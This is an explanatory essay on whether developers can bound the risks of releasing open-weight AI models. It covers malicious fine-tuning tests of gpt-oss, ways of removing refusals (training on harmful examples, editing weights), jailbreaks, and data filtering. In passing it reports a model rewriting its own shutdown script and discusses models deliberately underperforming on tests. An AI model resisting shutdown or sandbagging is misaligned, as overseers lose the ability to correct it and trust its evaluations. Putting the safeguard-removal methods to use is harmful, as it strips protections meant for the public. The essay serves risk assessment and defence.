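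OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could give it substantial extra training. The researchers took the attacker's part and first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its other abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking, with practice puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

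The main comparison was with o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level it calls High, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It answered long written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. With web browsing, it scored 3 to 5 points higher than R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

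The extra training hardly helped with hacking. Scores on the professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. In five simulated networks, where the model had to chain many steps into a complete attack, every model failed unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could already do in biology, but would not significantly advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

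The comparison with other open-weight models is conservative, because the researchers did not give those models the same harmful training and so probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. The comparison with o3 is weaker. The altered gpt-oss roughly equalled o3 in biology, so o3 was hardly an upper bound, and the conclusion depended on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 itself was below High.

Wallace and colleagues also list reasons their tests may have understated the model's full ability. Their training data was fairly small, and their tools were simple. They did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. In the hacking tests, the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits, struggling with tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. A better program around the model might fix some of these faults without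 changing the weights.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

At least one other developer has since run a similar test. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a study that used fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. In November, it initially kept the weights of its next model closed and planned to publish them a week later, after outside safety testing, according to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

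DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that treats downloadable weights more strictly than its online service. A model cleared for the service needs separate approval before DeepSeek releases its weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. Before releasing any model's weights, DeepSeek would test the model without the online service's safeguards for risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This test is weaker than OpenAI's, because a model without safeguards is still less dangerous than one trained to do harm.

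Testing without the filters still makes a large difference. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The experiment measured the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, but a developer that tested only the protected service would have reported less than a third of the rate for the downloaded model.

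DeepSeek's policy has three tiers. If a model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in a given area, the company can release it after routine tests. If it matches or beats that model, the company must also analyse possible catastrophic outcomes. If it reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek will release the weights only when the analysis shows an adequate, documented safety margin. 观察者网, the Chinese news site that published *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, so it is unclear whether the policy still applies.

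OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek all compare a new model with existing ones, which is much easier than showing that it is incapable of harm. But the baseline rises as stronger models are released. If each release scores 3 points higher than the best one before it, none looks like a large step, but ten releases raise the baseline by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this in 2025 and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. Under DeepSeek's policy, the limit for a routine release rises whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model.

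### How hard the testers should try

A test can serve as an upper bound only if the testers get at least as much out of the model as an attacker would. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that this may be feasible in principle, but that the tests of the time were extremely likely to miss important dangers or fail to bring out everything a model could do. The shortfall can be large. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a case in which researchers raised a model's performance on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times without changing the model itself, using techniques such as giving it tools and letting it reason step by step.

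To be safe, testers could put more effort into elicitation than any attacker would, but Google DeepMind's paper calls this "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". Testers can always find another way to improve a model's performance, so they have no natural place to stop, and they could spend the time on better safeguards instead. The 2024 paper on evaluations gives another reason: capable attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend months getting help from a model. But it adds that they may invest heavily if the model offers them something new or saves them enough money.

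Some developers aim to match attackers rather than exceed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that promises to scale its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it envisions. The reviewers scored this commitment 75% and asked what resources the company assumed those attackers had. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether the test gives an upper bound or a best estimate.

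Google DeepMind's doubt is more convincing for a model that stays on the developer's servers. If someone finds a better technique, the developer can test again and tighten the safeguards. Testers inside the company also have advantages over outsiders, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. For an open-weight model, outsiders can make such versions themselves, and the developer gets only one chance to test before release.

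### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

If the pessimistic bound for a repository exceeds the dose limit, the regulator has no grounds to grant a licence. When the pessimistic bound on a model's capabilities exceeded the threshold, AI developers have released the model with stronger safeguards.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stricter protection for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model, but announced that it could no longer do so for Opus 4. It applied the stricter protection as a precaution, although it had not established that the model could give such help. OpenAI also treated its ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology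 that July.

The rule requires anyone who claims the model is safe to prove it. It also saves work, since a developer that has already adopted the safeguards does not need to measure exactly how dangerous the model is. However, biologists and security researchers may face refusals from a model that would have done no harm.

A developer of open-weight models cannot rely on such safeguards. Filters like those on Anthropic's servers do not come with a downloaded model, and Wallace and colleagues showed how easily further training removes refusals. If the bound fails, the developer has to withhold the weights, at least for a time, or justify the release in some other way.

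By late 2026 the inability argument had become much harder to make for the strongest models. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues placed the leading models well below High in hacking. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) notes that developers now describe a major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI as a credible concern in their model reports. A developer can still argue inability for a weaker model, or for a particular task that even the best models fail.

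The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks the companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Code does not set the size of the margin, but it requires the margin to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model could do, and safeguards that people get around.

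It is difficult to set the size of a safety margin for an AI model because nobody has a unit for capability. Nagra could report a 2,000-fold margin for spent fuel because its calculated dose and the Swiss guideline were both in millisieverts a year, but no one can state how many times more capable a model would have to be before it could help with a weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes setting the margin in months instead, or in "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. The tests then have to show that the model is at least that far from the dangerous level, so that the developer has time to prepare.

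A margin in months is only as reliable as the forecast of how fast models will improve, and the bound was supposed to replace such forecasts. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. Todd's forecasts had put it at 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, so a margin based on them would have allowed years for that rise.

### What a run of failures can prove

Statistics gives a margin that does have a unit. Suppose that a model has the same chance p of succeeding at each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see none in 300 attempts can take as their upper limit the value of p that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

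(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

They can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds at most about 1% of the time. An attacker can try more than once, however, and at a success rate of 1% the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Even 300 failures in a row are compatible with an attacker who, given 100 attempts, succeeds at least once more often than not. To be 95% confident that 100 attempts have no more than a 5% chance of producing a success, the testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row, or about 58 trials for every attempt the attacker can make.

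Repeated attempts help more with some tasks than others. Someone looking for a flaw in open-source software can run the program privately and see at once whether an attack works. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-resourced attacker working in private might be able to make that many tries, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. In biology, each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work, and a failure may not reveal what went wrong.

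The trials also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task often are not. If the 300 trials consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model either can do a task or cannot, the effective sample size is 30. The upper limit is then about 10% of such tasks instead of 1%.

For the five simulated networks in OpenAI's test, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 45%. If the five were a random sample, a model that could break into 45% of similar networks would still have a 5% chance of failing on all five. The true figure was probably much lower, because four of the five were easy and the models failed even on those. But this argument relies on knowing which networks are harder, rather than on counting failures.

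All these limits apply only to the prompts and tools the testers used, and the failures they counted don't rule out a higher success rate with other methods. A technique that raises success twentyfold, as happened on the hacking benchmark, would turn a limit of 1% into one of 20%.

### How a bound ages

An attacker can buy more AI capability for the same money each year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen 13-fold a year.

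Suppose testers spend $100,000 trying to make a model do something dangerous, and fail. Their result covers attackers who would spend up to that amount. If the same effort costs a thirteenth as much a year later, the result then covers only attackers who would spend up to about $7,700. After two years at that rate, the limit is about $590.

The rate depends heavily on what one measures. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after AI first reaches a given score and more slowly later. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted index from more than 21,000 published prices, and it fell by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more computation per task. The table shows the largest attacker that the $100,000 test would still cover after a year.

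| Fall in cost over the year | Budget still covered |
|---|---|
| 75-fold (Roodman and Bye, when a score is new) | $1,300 |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | $7,700 |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, two years later) | $21,000 |
| About twofold (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | $48,000 |
| None (Zhu, per completed task) | $100,000 |

The 13-fold rate probably exaggerates how quickly a test of one open-weight model goes out of date. Much of the fall in price comes from new models that do the same work more cheaply, and the weights of the old model do not change. An attacker who keeps using the old model benefits only from cheaper hardware, more efficient software and better elicitation. An attacker who switches to a newer model falls under that model's safety case. But elicitation can improve suddenly, and nobody could predict that from a price index.

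OpenAI's imagined attacker had a computing budget of at least $1 million in August 2025. At the 13-fold annual rate, about $33,000 would have bought the same effort by December 2026. Many more people could afford that, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the model. At the same rate, a developer that wanted its bound to cover $100,000 attackers for two years after release would have to spend about $17 million on elicitation beforehand, which would look too conservative at release but might be barely enough two years later.

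### Looking for a conservation law

The most reliable bounds for a repository come from quantities that cannot grow, such as the oxygen available to corrode copper in a sealed Swedish tunnel. Some quantities are fixed for an AI model too, but it is hard to get a useful bound from them.

One upper bound is the size of the model. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they fill about 60 gigabytes, and the model cannot hold more information than that. The text of a thousand-page manual takes up about 3 megabytes, so 20,000 such manuals would fit. The limit is certain, but it is far too high to rule anything out, like the Swedish calculation that allowed 61 tonnes of salt to build up around a canister.

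Computation looks more promising, because an attacker with a fixed budget can pay for only so many attempts or so much extra training. To turn that into a limit on harm, an analyst needs to know how much ability each unit of computation adds. In the oxygen calculation, chemistry fixes the corresponding number at four copper atoms for each oxygen molecule, but in AI the number keeps changing. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 725 times less.

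Extra computation sometimes stops raising a model's score. When Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer each biology question and took the most common answer, adding more copies did not help. In hacking, none of the additional methods they tried raised the score by more than four percentage points. These results resemble the iodine dose in Nagra's Swiss analysis, which levels off once the fuel has no iodine left to release. Nagra's analysts knew how much iodine the fuel contained, but nobody knows how much more a model could do, so a plateau in its scores may only mean that the testers ran out of good methods.

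The third candidate is missing training data. A model that has never seen the knowledge a dangerous task requires may be unable to supply it. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the data it used from several biology collections. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest.

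That is a weak test of the idea, since half the material was still there. Removing all of it might do more, and Thinking Machines Lab calls the question an active area of research without an established solution. Even complete removal would be less secure than sealing a tunnel, because an attacker can put the knowledge back by giving the model a web browser, as the altered gpt-oss had, or by training it on the documents its developer left out. A model may also work out a missing step from general science. Removing the data makes an attack harder and may deter beginners, but it doesn't put an upper bound on what the model can do.

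All of these arguments assume that a model's failures in testing reflect the limits of what it can do. Copper corrodes at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a model might recognise a test and perform below its ability, either because somebody has tampered with it or because of something it learned in training. The testers would then mistake its low score for an upper bound. Developers take this possibility seriously. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, had Apollo Research, a safety organisation, check Inkling for signs of scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

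Training a model on the dangerous task is the best available check, because the training rewards success and so works against any tendency to underperform. Clymer and colleagues therefore include a separate step in the inability argument to show that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the model can do. It may not, because this kind of training can reinforce only what the model tries, and the model may never try the approach that would work. The altered gpt-oss often gave up on promising approaches to the hacking puzzles. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to limited general ability, which is the likelier explanation for a model of that strength, but a more capable model could produce the same scores by deliberately underperforming.

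## Upper bounds on the harm from misuse of an AI model

A developer that cannot show that its model lacks a dangerous ability can still try to show that people will do little harm with it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats this as the alternative to arguing that the model lacks the ability. Once a model can do dangerous things, the safety case has to rest on measures that stop people from misusing it. The analyst then has to put an upper bound on the harm itself, which requires knowing about attackers and their targets as well as the model.

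### From attempts to harm

The harm from misuse depends on how many people try, how much the model adds to each person's chance of success (the uplift), and how much damage a success does:

extra harm per year = attempts × uplift × harm per success

Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt some kind of attack, and that 0.1% of them succeed without AI. The developer argues that its model can raise the success rate to 0.5% at most. Then

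1,000 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 4

so the model causes at most four extra successes a year, besides the one that would have happened anyway. If each does $10 million of damage, the extra harm is at most $40 million.

A cautious analyst might double each of the three factors. With 2,000 attempts, an uplift of 0.8 percentage points and $20 million per success, the extra harm is $320 million, eight times as much. Doubling the 0.5% ceiling instead of the uplift would make it nine times as much. The British nuclear operators complained of this compounding.

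The formula also assumes that the model does not lead more people to try. If cheap AI raised the number of attempts to 3,000, there would be 15 successes instead of one, so the model would have caused 14 extra successes rather than four. The number of hacking attempts, at least, will probably rise. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work.

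The three factors differ in how much anyone knows about them. Hacking is common enough for agencies to count incidents, although they miss those that victims never notice or report. Serious biological attacks are so rare that past cases provide almost no basis for estimating a rate. Researchers can measure uplift by giving the same task to people with and without the model. For weapons, however, they have to use harmless substitute tasks, and someone must then judge what the results mean for the real task.

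As with the Cumbrian well, a few extreme cases can account for most of the average harm per success. If 99 successes out of 100 cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million. An analyst whose records missed the extreme case would estimate the average at $1 million.

As in the example of the shifting fault, an average can be correct without showing how bad one period could be. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody publishes a method that raises the success rate by 40 percentage points, and that otherwise the model adds nothing. The expected number of extra successes is still four a year, but in a year when somebody published the method there would be 400.

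### Turning test results into a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could fill in this chain. The hypothetical developer runs an AI assistant on its own servers and already knows that, without safeguards, the assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

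The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, paid for each success, tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how long each member takes to get past the safeguards on a given number of requests. Constant account bans would disrupt the test, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the red team's results.

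Experts also estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with the time spent, both without AI and with an unprotected version of the assistant. The developer combines these estimates with the red team's times. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

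In this model, the safeguards make attackers work longer to get answers, and some attackers give up. The answers are as useful as they would be without the safeguards.

For example, suppose that an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker needs 80. Suppose also that 1,000 people try each year, that 600 of them would persist for 20 days but only 50 for 80 days, and that getting all the answers raises a person's chance of success by 0.4 percentage points. The unprotected assistant would then cause 2.4 extra successes a year and the protected one 0.2. If 200 people would persist for 80 days, the protected figure would be 0.8, four times as high, even though the test results would be the same.

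Clymer and colleagues' model has seven inputs. Experts estimate four of them by judgment alone: the number of attempts, the time attackers are willing to spend, the damage per success and the chance of success without AI. They use capability tests to help estimate two more: the chance of success with the unprotected assistant and the number of requests a day. The seventh, the time needed to get past the safeguards, is the only one that comes directly from an experiment, and the developer still has to extrapolate from the result.

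Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They acknowledge that some of its assumptions, such as a fixed number of attempts a year, are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. They also warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The method works poorly for harms that need only a few requests or happen within days, because it relies on attackers needing time.

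They also simulated many deployments in which novices began their attempts at different times and someone then found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the assistant to answer anything. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because attempts already under way needed time to succeed. The developer in their example promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time.

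Clymer and colleagues left open-weight models out of their safety case, but their formula can be used to estimate the effect of releasing the weights. Once one person has removed the safeguards and shared the modified model, the extra time E(r) is close to zero for everyone else, and the number of extra successes in the example above returns to 2.4. The developer has lost its only directly measured input. The three months' warning is no use either, because the developer cannot restrict access to copies that people have already downloaded.

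### Which safeguards survive the release of the weights

Most safeguards on a hosted model work because every request passes through the developer's computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, control access to it or withdraw it. The table shows how publishing the weights affects each layer of safeguards.

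| Safeguard | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | Do not apply to private copies |
| Filters on requests and answers | Apply only where a hosting company chooses to run them |
| Repairs and withdrawal | Do not reach existing copies |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Stays in the model, but users can remove it |
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Stays missing until someone supplies it |
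| Defences of the people and systems under attack | Unaffected |

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes adding a layer of protection in hardware, with chips that verify what runs on them and limit the computing power available to unverified work. This would apply to downloaded models too, but older chips lack such features. Gomes also points out that removing a model's refusals takes very little computation, so a limit on large training runs would not prevent it. Gomes also wants legal liability for companies that deploy modified models, which would encourage them to be careful but would hardly deter somebody planning an attack.

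### Removing a model's refusals

Refusal training resembles the copper canisters that SKB removed from its calculations, except that researchers can remove the training from the model itself. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software for doing this and measuring the difference it makes. They tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

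They removed the refusals in two ways. First, they trained the model further on just 51 harmful requests with helpful answers. Second, without any training, they found the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce that pattern. They also trained some models on harmless examples, because ordinary customisation can weaken refusals by accident.

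Their measure of danger has two parts:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model tries to answer. The "safety gap" is the increase in accuracy times compliance when the model no longer refuses.

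On biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%. Altering the models hardly changed their accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. For a model with 85% accuracy, a rise in compliance from 5% to 95% would raise the product of compliance and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.81. The original models scored about equally low at every size, so testing only those would not have shown that the larger models were more dangerous once altered.

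Refusal training therefore made these models less likely to help but did not remove their knowledge. SKB's repository still had the clay and the rock as barriers without its canisters, whereas these models had no other internal safeguard once the refusals were gone. SKB's case was also hypothetical, but anyone with suitable hardware can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so a developer should treat their removal as an expected event.

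The score is only a rough guide to danger. Nobody checked whether the answers to the dangerous requests were correct, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that a model might know less about dangerous topics than about harmless ones. In other research on the same multiple-choice biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the smallest Llama model's 55% may reflect little real knowledge. Further training on harmful examples typically lowered the quality of the models' answers to ordinary questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though editing the weights did not. The study covered only two model families, neither of which had safeguards built to resist tampering.

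The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran into the same problem when it tested a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved writing attack code without a stated malicious purpose. CAISI tried to get around the refusals only by changing the prompts. It describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, but a safety case needs an upper bound.

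### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If removing refusals exposes what a model knows, a developer can try to ensure that it never learns the dangerous parts. OpenAI tried a partial version of this with gpt-oss. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more thoroughly by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on the full data. For others, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which made up about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless.

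On the harder of two tests, which did not let the models compare possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance at questions related to biological threats, and their other abilities showed no loss. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps.

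That is a large improvement over refusal training, but the attack was small. It took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 if each rented for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They think the real obstacle would be good training material, since the harmless dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But they did not measure how much material an attacker would need, and someone could make a dataset once and share it. They also say that tests like theirs can give only a lower bound on the worst case.

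The filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied to them, and they answered well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. But the researchers had designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so a person who can find the right document may not need the model. The test does not show how much a filtered model would help a beginner with a long paper they could not follow.

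Another technique, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its processing of harmful text breaks down. Models with both protections could not use the supplied abstracts, so each method covered a weakness of the other. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers retrained the models and then supplied the abstracts. Retraining requires access to the weights, so that access was a common cause of failure for the two layers.

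Filtering may not work for every kind of danger. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another group had trained on data with toxic text removed, and these were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. Hacking knowledge is probably hard to filter too, because much of it is ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues' own models were also far smaller than gpt-oss and weak for their size, and the team calls for tests on larger ones.

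### Comparing a release with models already available

If none of these layers gives a firm bound, a developer can argue that its model adds little to the harm people could already do with existing ones. An attacker who can already download an equally good model gains nothing from the release of this one. The argument is sound for a single release, and it requires much less knowledge than estimating the total harm. For example, an analyst can argue that a new model makes each attacker at most 5% more successful without knowing how many attackers there are.

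As with test scores, the difficulty comes with repetition. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the harm that was possible before it, then

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

and the total has risen by 63%, although every developer's statement was true. This assumes that each model improves on the last. Ten similar models released in the same week would add only about 5% between them, since an attacker needs only one.

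A regulator could prevent this drift by fixing the baseline. Suppose it allowed open-weight models to add no more than 20% to the harm that was possible in January. Three releases that each added 5% would bring the increase to 16%, and a fourth would take it to 22%. The fourth developer would have to hold its model back even though it would add the same 5% as the first. Somebody would also have to track the total increase across every company in every country, which no single developer can do.

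An open-weight model can pose more risk than a hosted model of equal ability, because the company hosting a model can watch for misuse and close accounts. A developer therefore can't show that its open-weight model adds no risk just by showing that it can do no more than a hosted model anyone can already pay to use. For example, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, but Anthropic can act against misuse of its hosted model. Gomes objects that hosted models are not secure either, and cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of an older OpenAI model through OpenAI's own customisation service for less than $0.20. That weakens the distinction but doesn't remove it, because a company can close such a service but can't recall weights it has released.

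Price also affects the comparison, since cheaper models allow more attempts. AISI ran models on simulated company networks and calculated that one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude, though V4-Pro did not get as far into the networks.

### The lag as time to prepare

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. If they can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar open-weight models appear, the release does less harm. The argument works only if

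time defenders need < time before an open-weight model catches up

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found in October that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before. The lag across all abilities seems to be shorter. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it at 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

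These estimates use different tests, so they do not show whether the gap in hacking has widened since July. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The closed models are still improving, and NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* in December. Six months' preparation, like a safety margin set in months, therefore depends on a forecast of the next open-weight model and of how fast thousands of organisations install patches.

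### What happened in autumn 2026

GLM-5.3 was an early test of how much harm a capable open-weight model would do. Some commentators had said that Mythos Preview would be a disaster in criminal hands, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed, and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April.

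Within weeks, software companies disclosed a wave of critical flaws and reports of hacking increased. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the argument, but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now expected the software industry to go through a costly period of adjustment.

The official evidence also changed quickly. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that companies were finding and repairing flaws faster than ever, and that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. A developer that had treated the earlier lack of a visible rise as proof of a low upper bound would have been relying on a count that omitted attacks victims and agencies had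 not yet noticed or counted.

The November warning provides evidence about some parts of the misuse chain. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which would raise the number of attempts and the chance of success. But the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

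That is evidence of real uplift, but the NCSC did not say how many of the attacks used open-weight models, so we can't tell from its warning how many would have happened without them. The resold access also shows that closed models contribute to the harm. And because the warning is about hacking, it is only weak evidence about uplift in biology.

### Attackers adapt, and so do defences

A critic of the whole approach can point out that groundwater does not look for the weakest canister. Suppose there are ten ways past a set of safeguards, and each has a 10% chance of being unguarded. Water that follows one of them at random gets through 10% of the time. An attacker who can try all ten gets through unless every one is guarded, and the chance of finding a gap is

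1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Attackers also learn from failure and share what works, whereas the rock around a repository does not change in response to the safety case. A success rate measured this year may therefore underestimate next year's, even if the model has not changed.

Defenders adapt too, and can use the same models to find flaws first. A single repair can protect every user of a program. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

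A published security fix can even help attackers until users install it. Lee, in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study fixes that a browser maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The remedy is to deliver fixes sooner, but many organisations are slow to install them. Lambert points out that an attacker with a working attack must still get a victim to visit a prepared website.

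AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. David Chismon of the NCSC expects this because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can keep retrying with an unreliable tool, but a defender's unreliable tool can itself do damage by shutting down the wrong system. However, the NCSC found current attack tools noisy and easy to detect, at least until someone builds quieter ones.

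The reply that defences adapt is therefore strongest for well-run software services, which can install a repair within days. It is weaker for hospitals with old equipment, and weaker still for biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Clymer and colleagues' formula can account for such defences by lowering the chance of success or the harm per success. But the developer of an open-weight model does not control these defences, so the developer's upper bound would depend on how quickly other people act.
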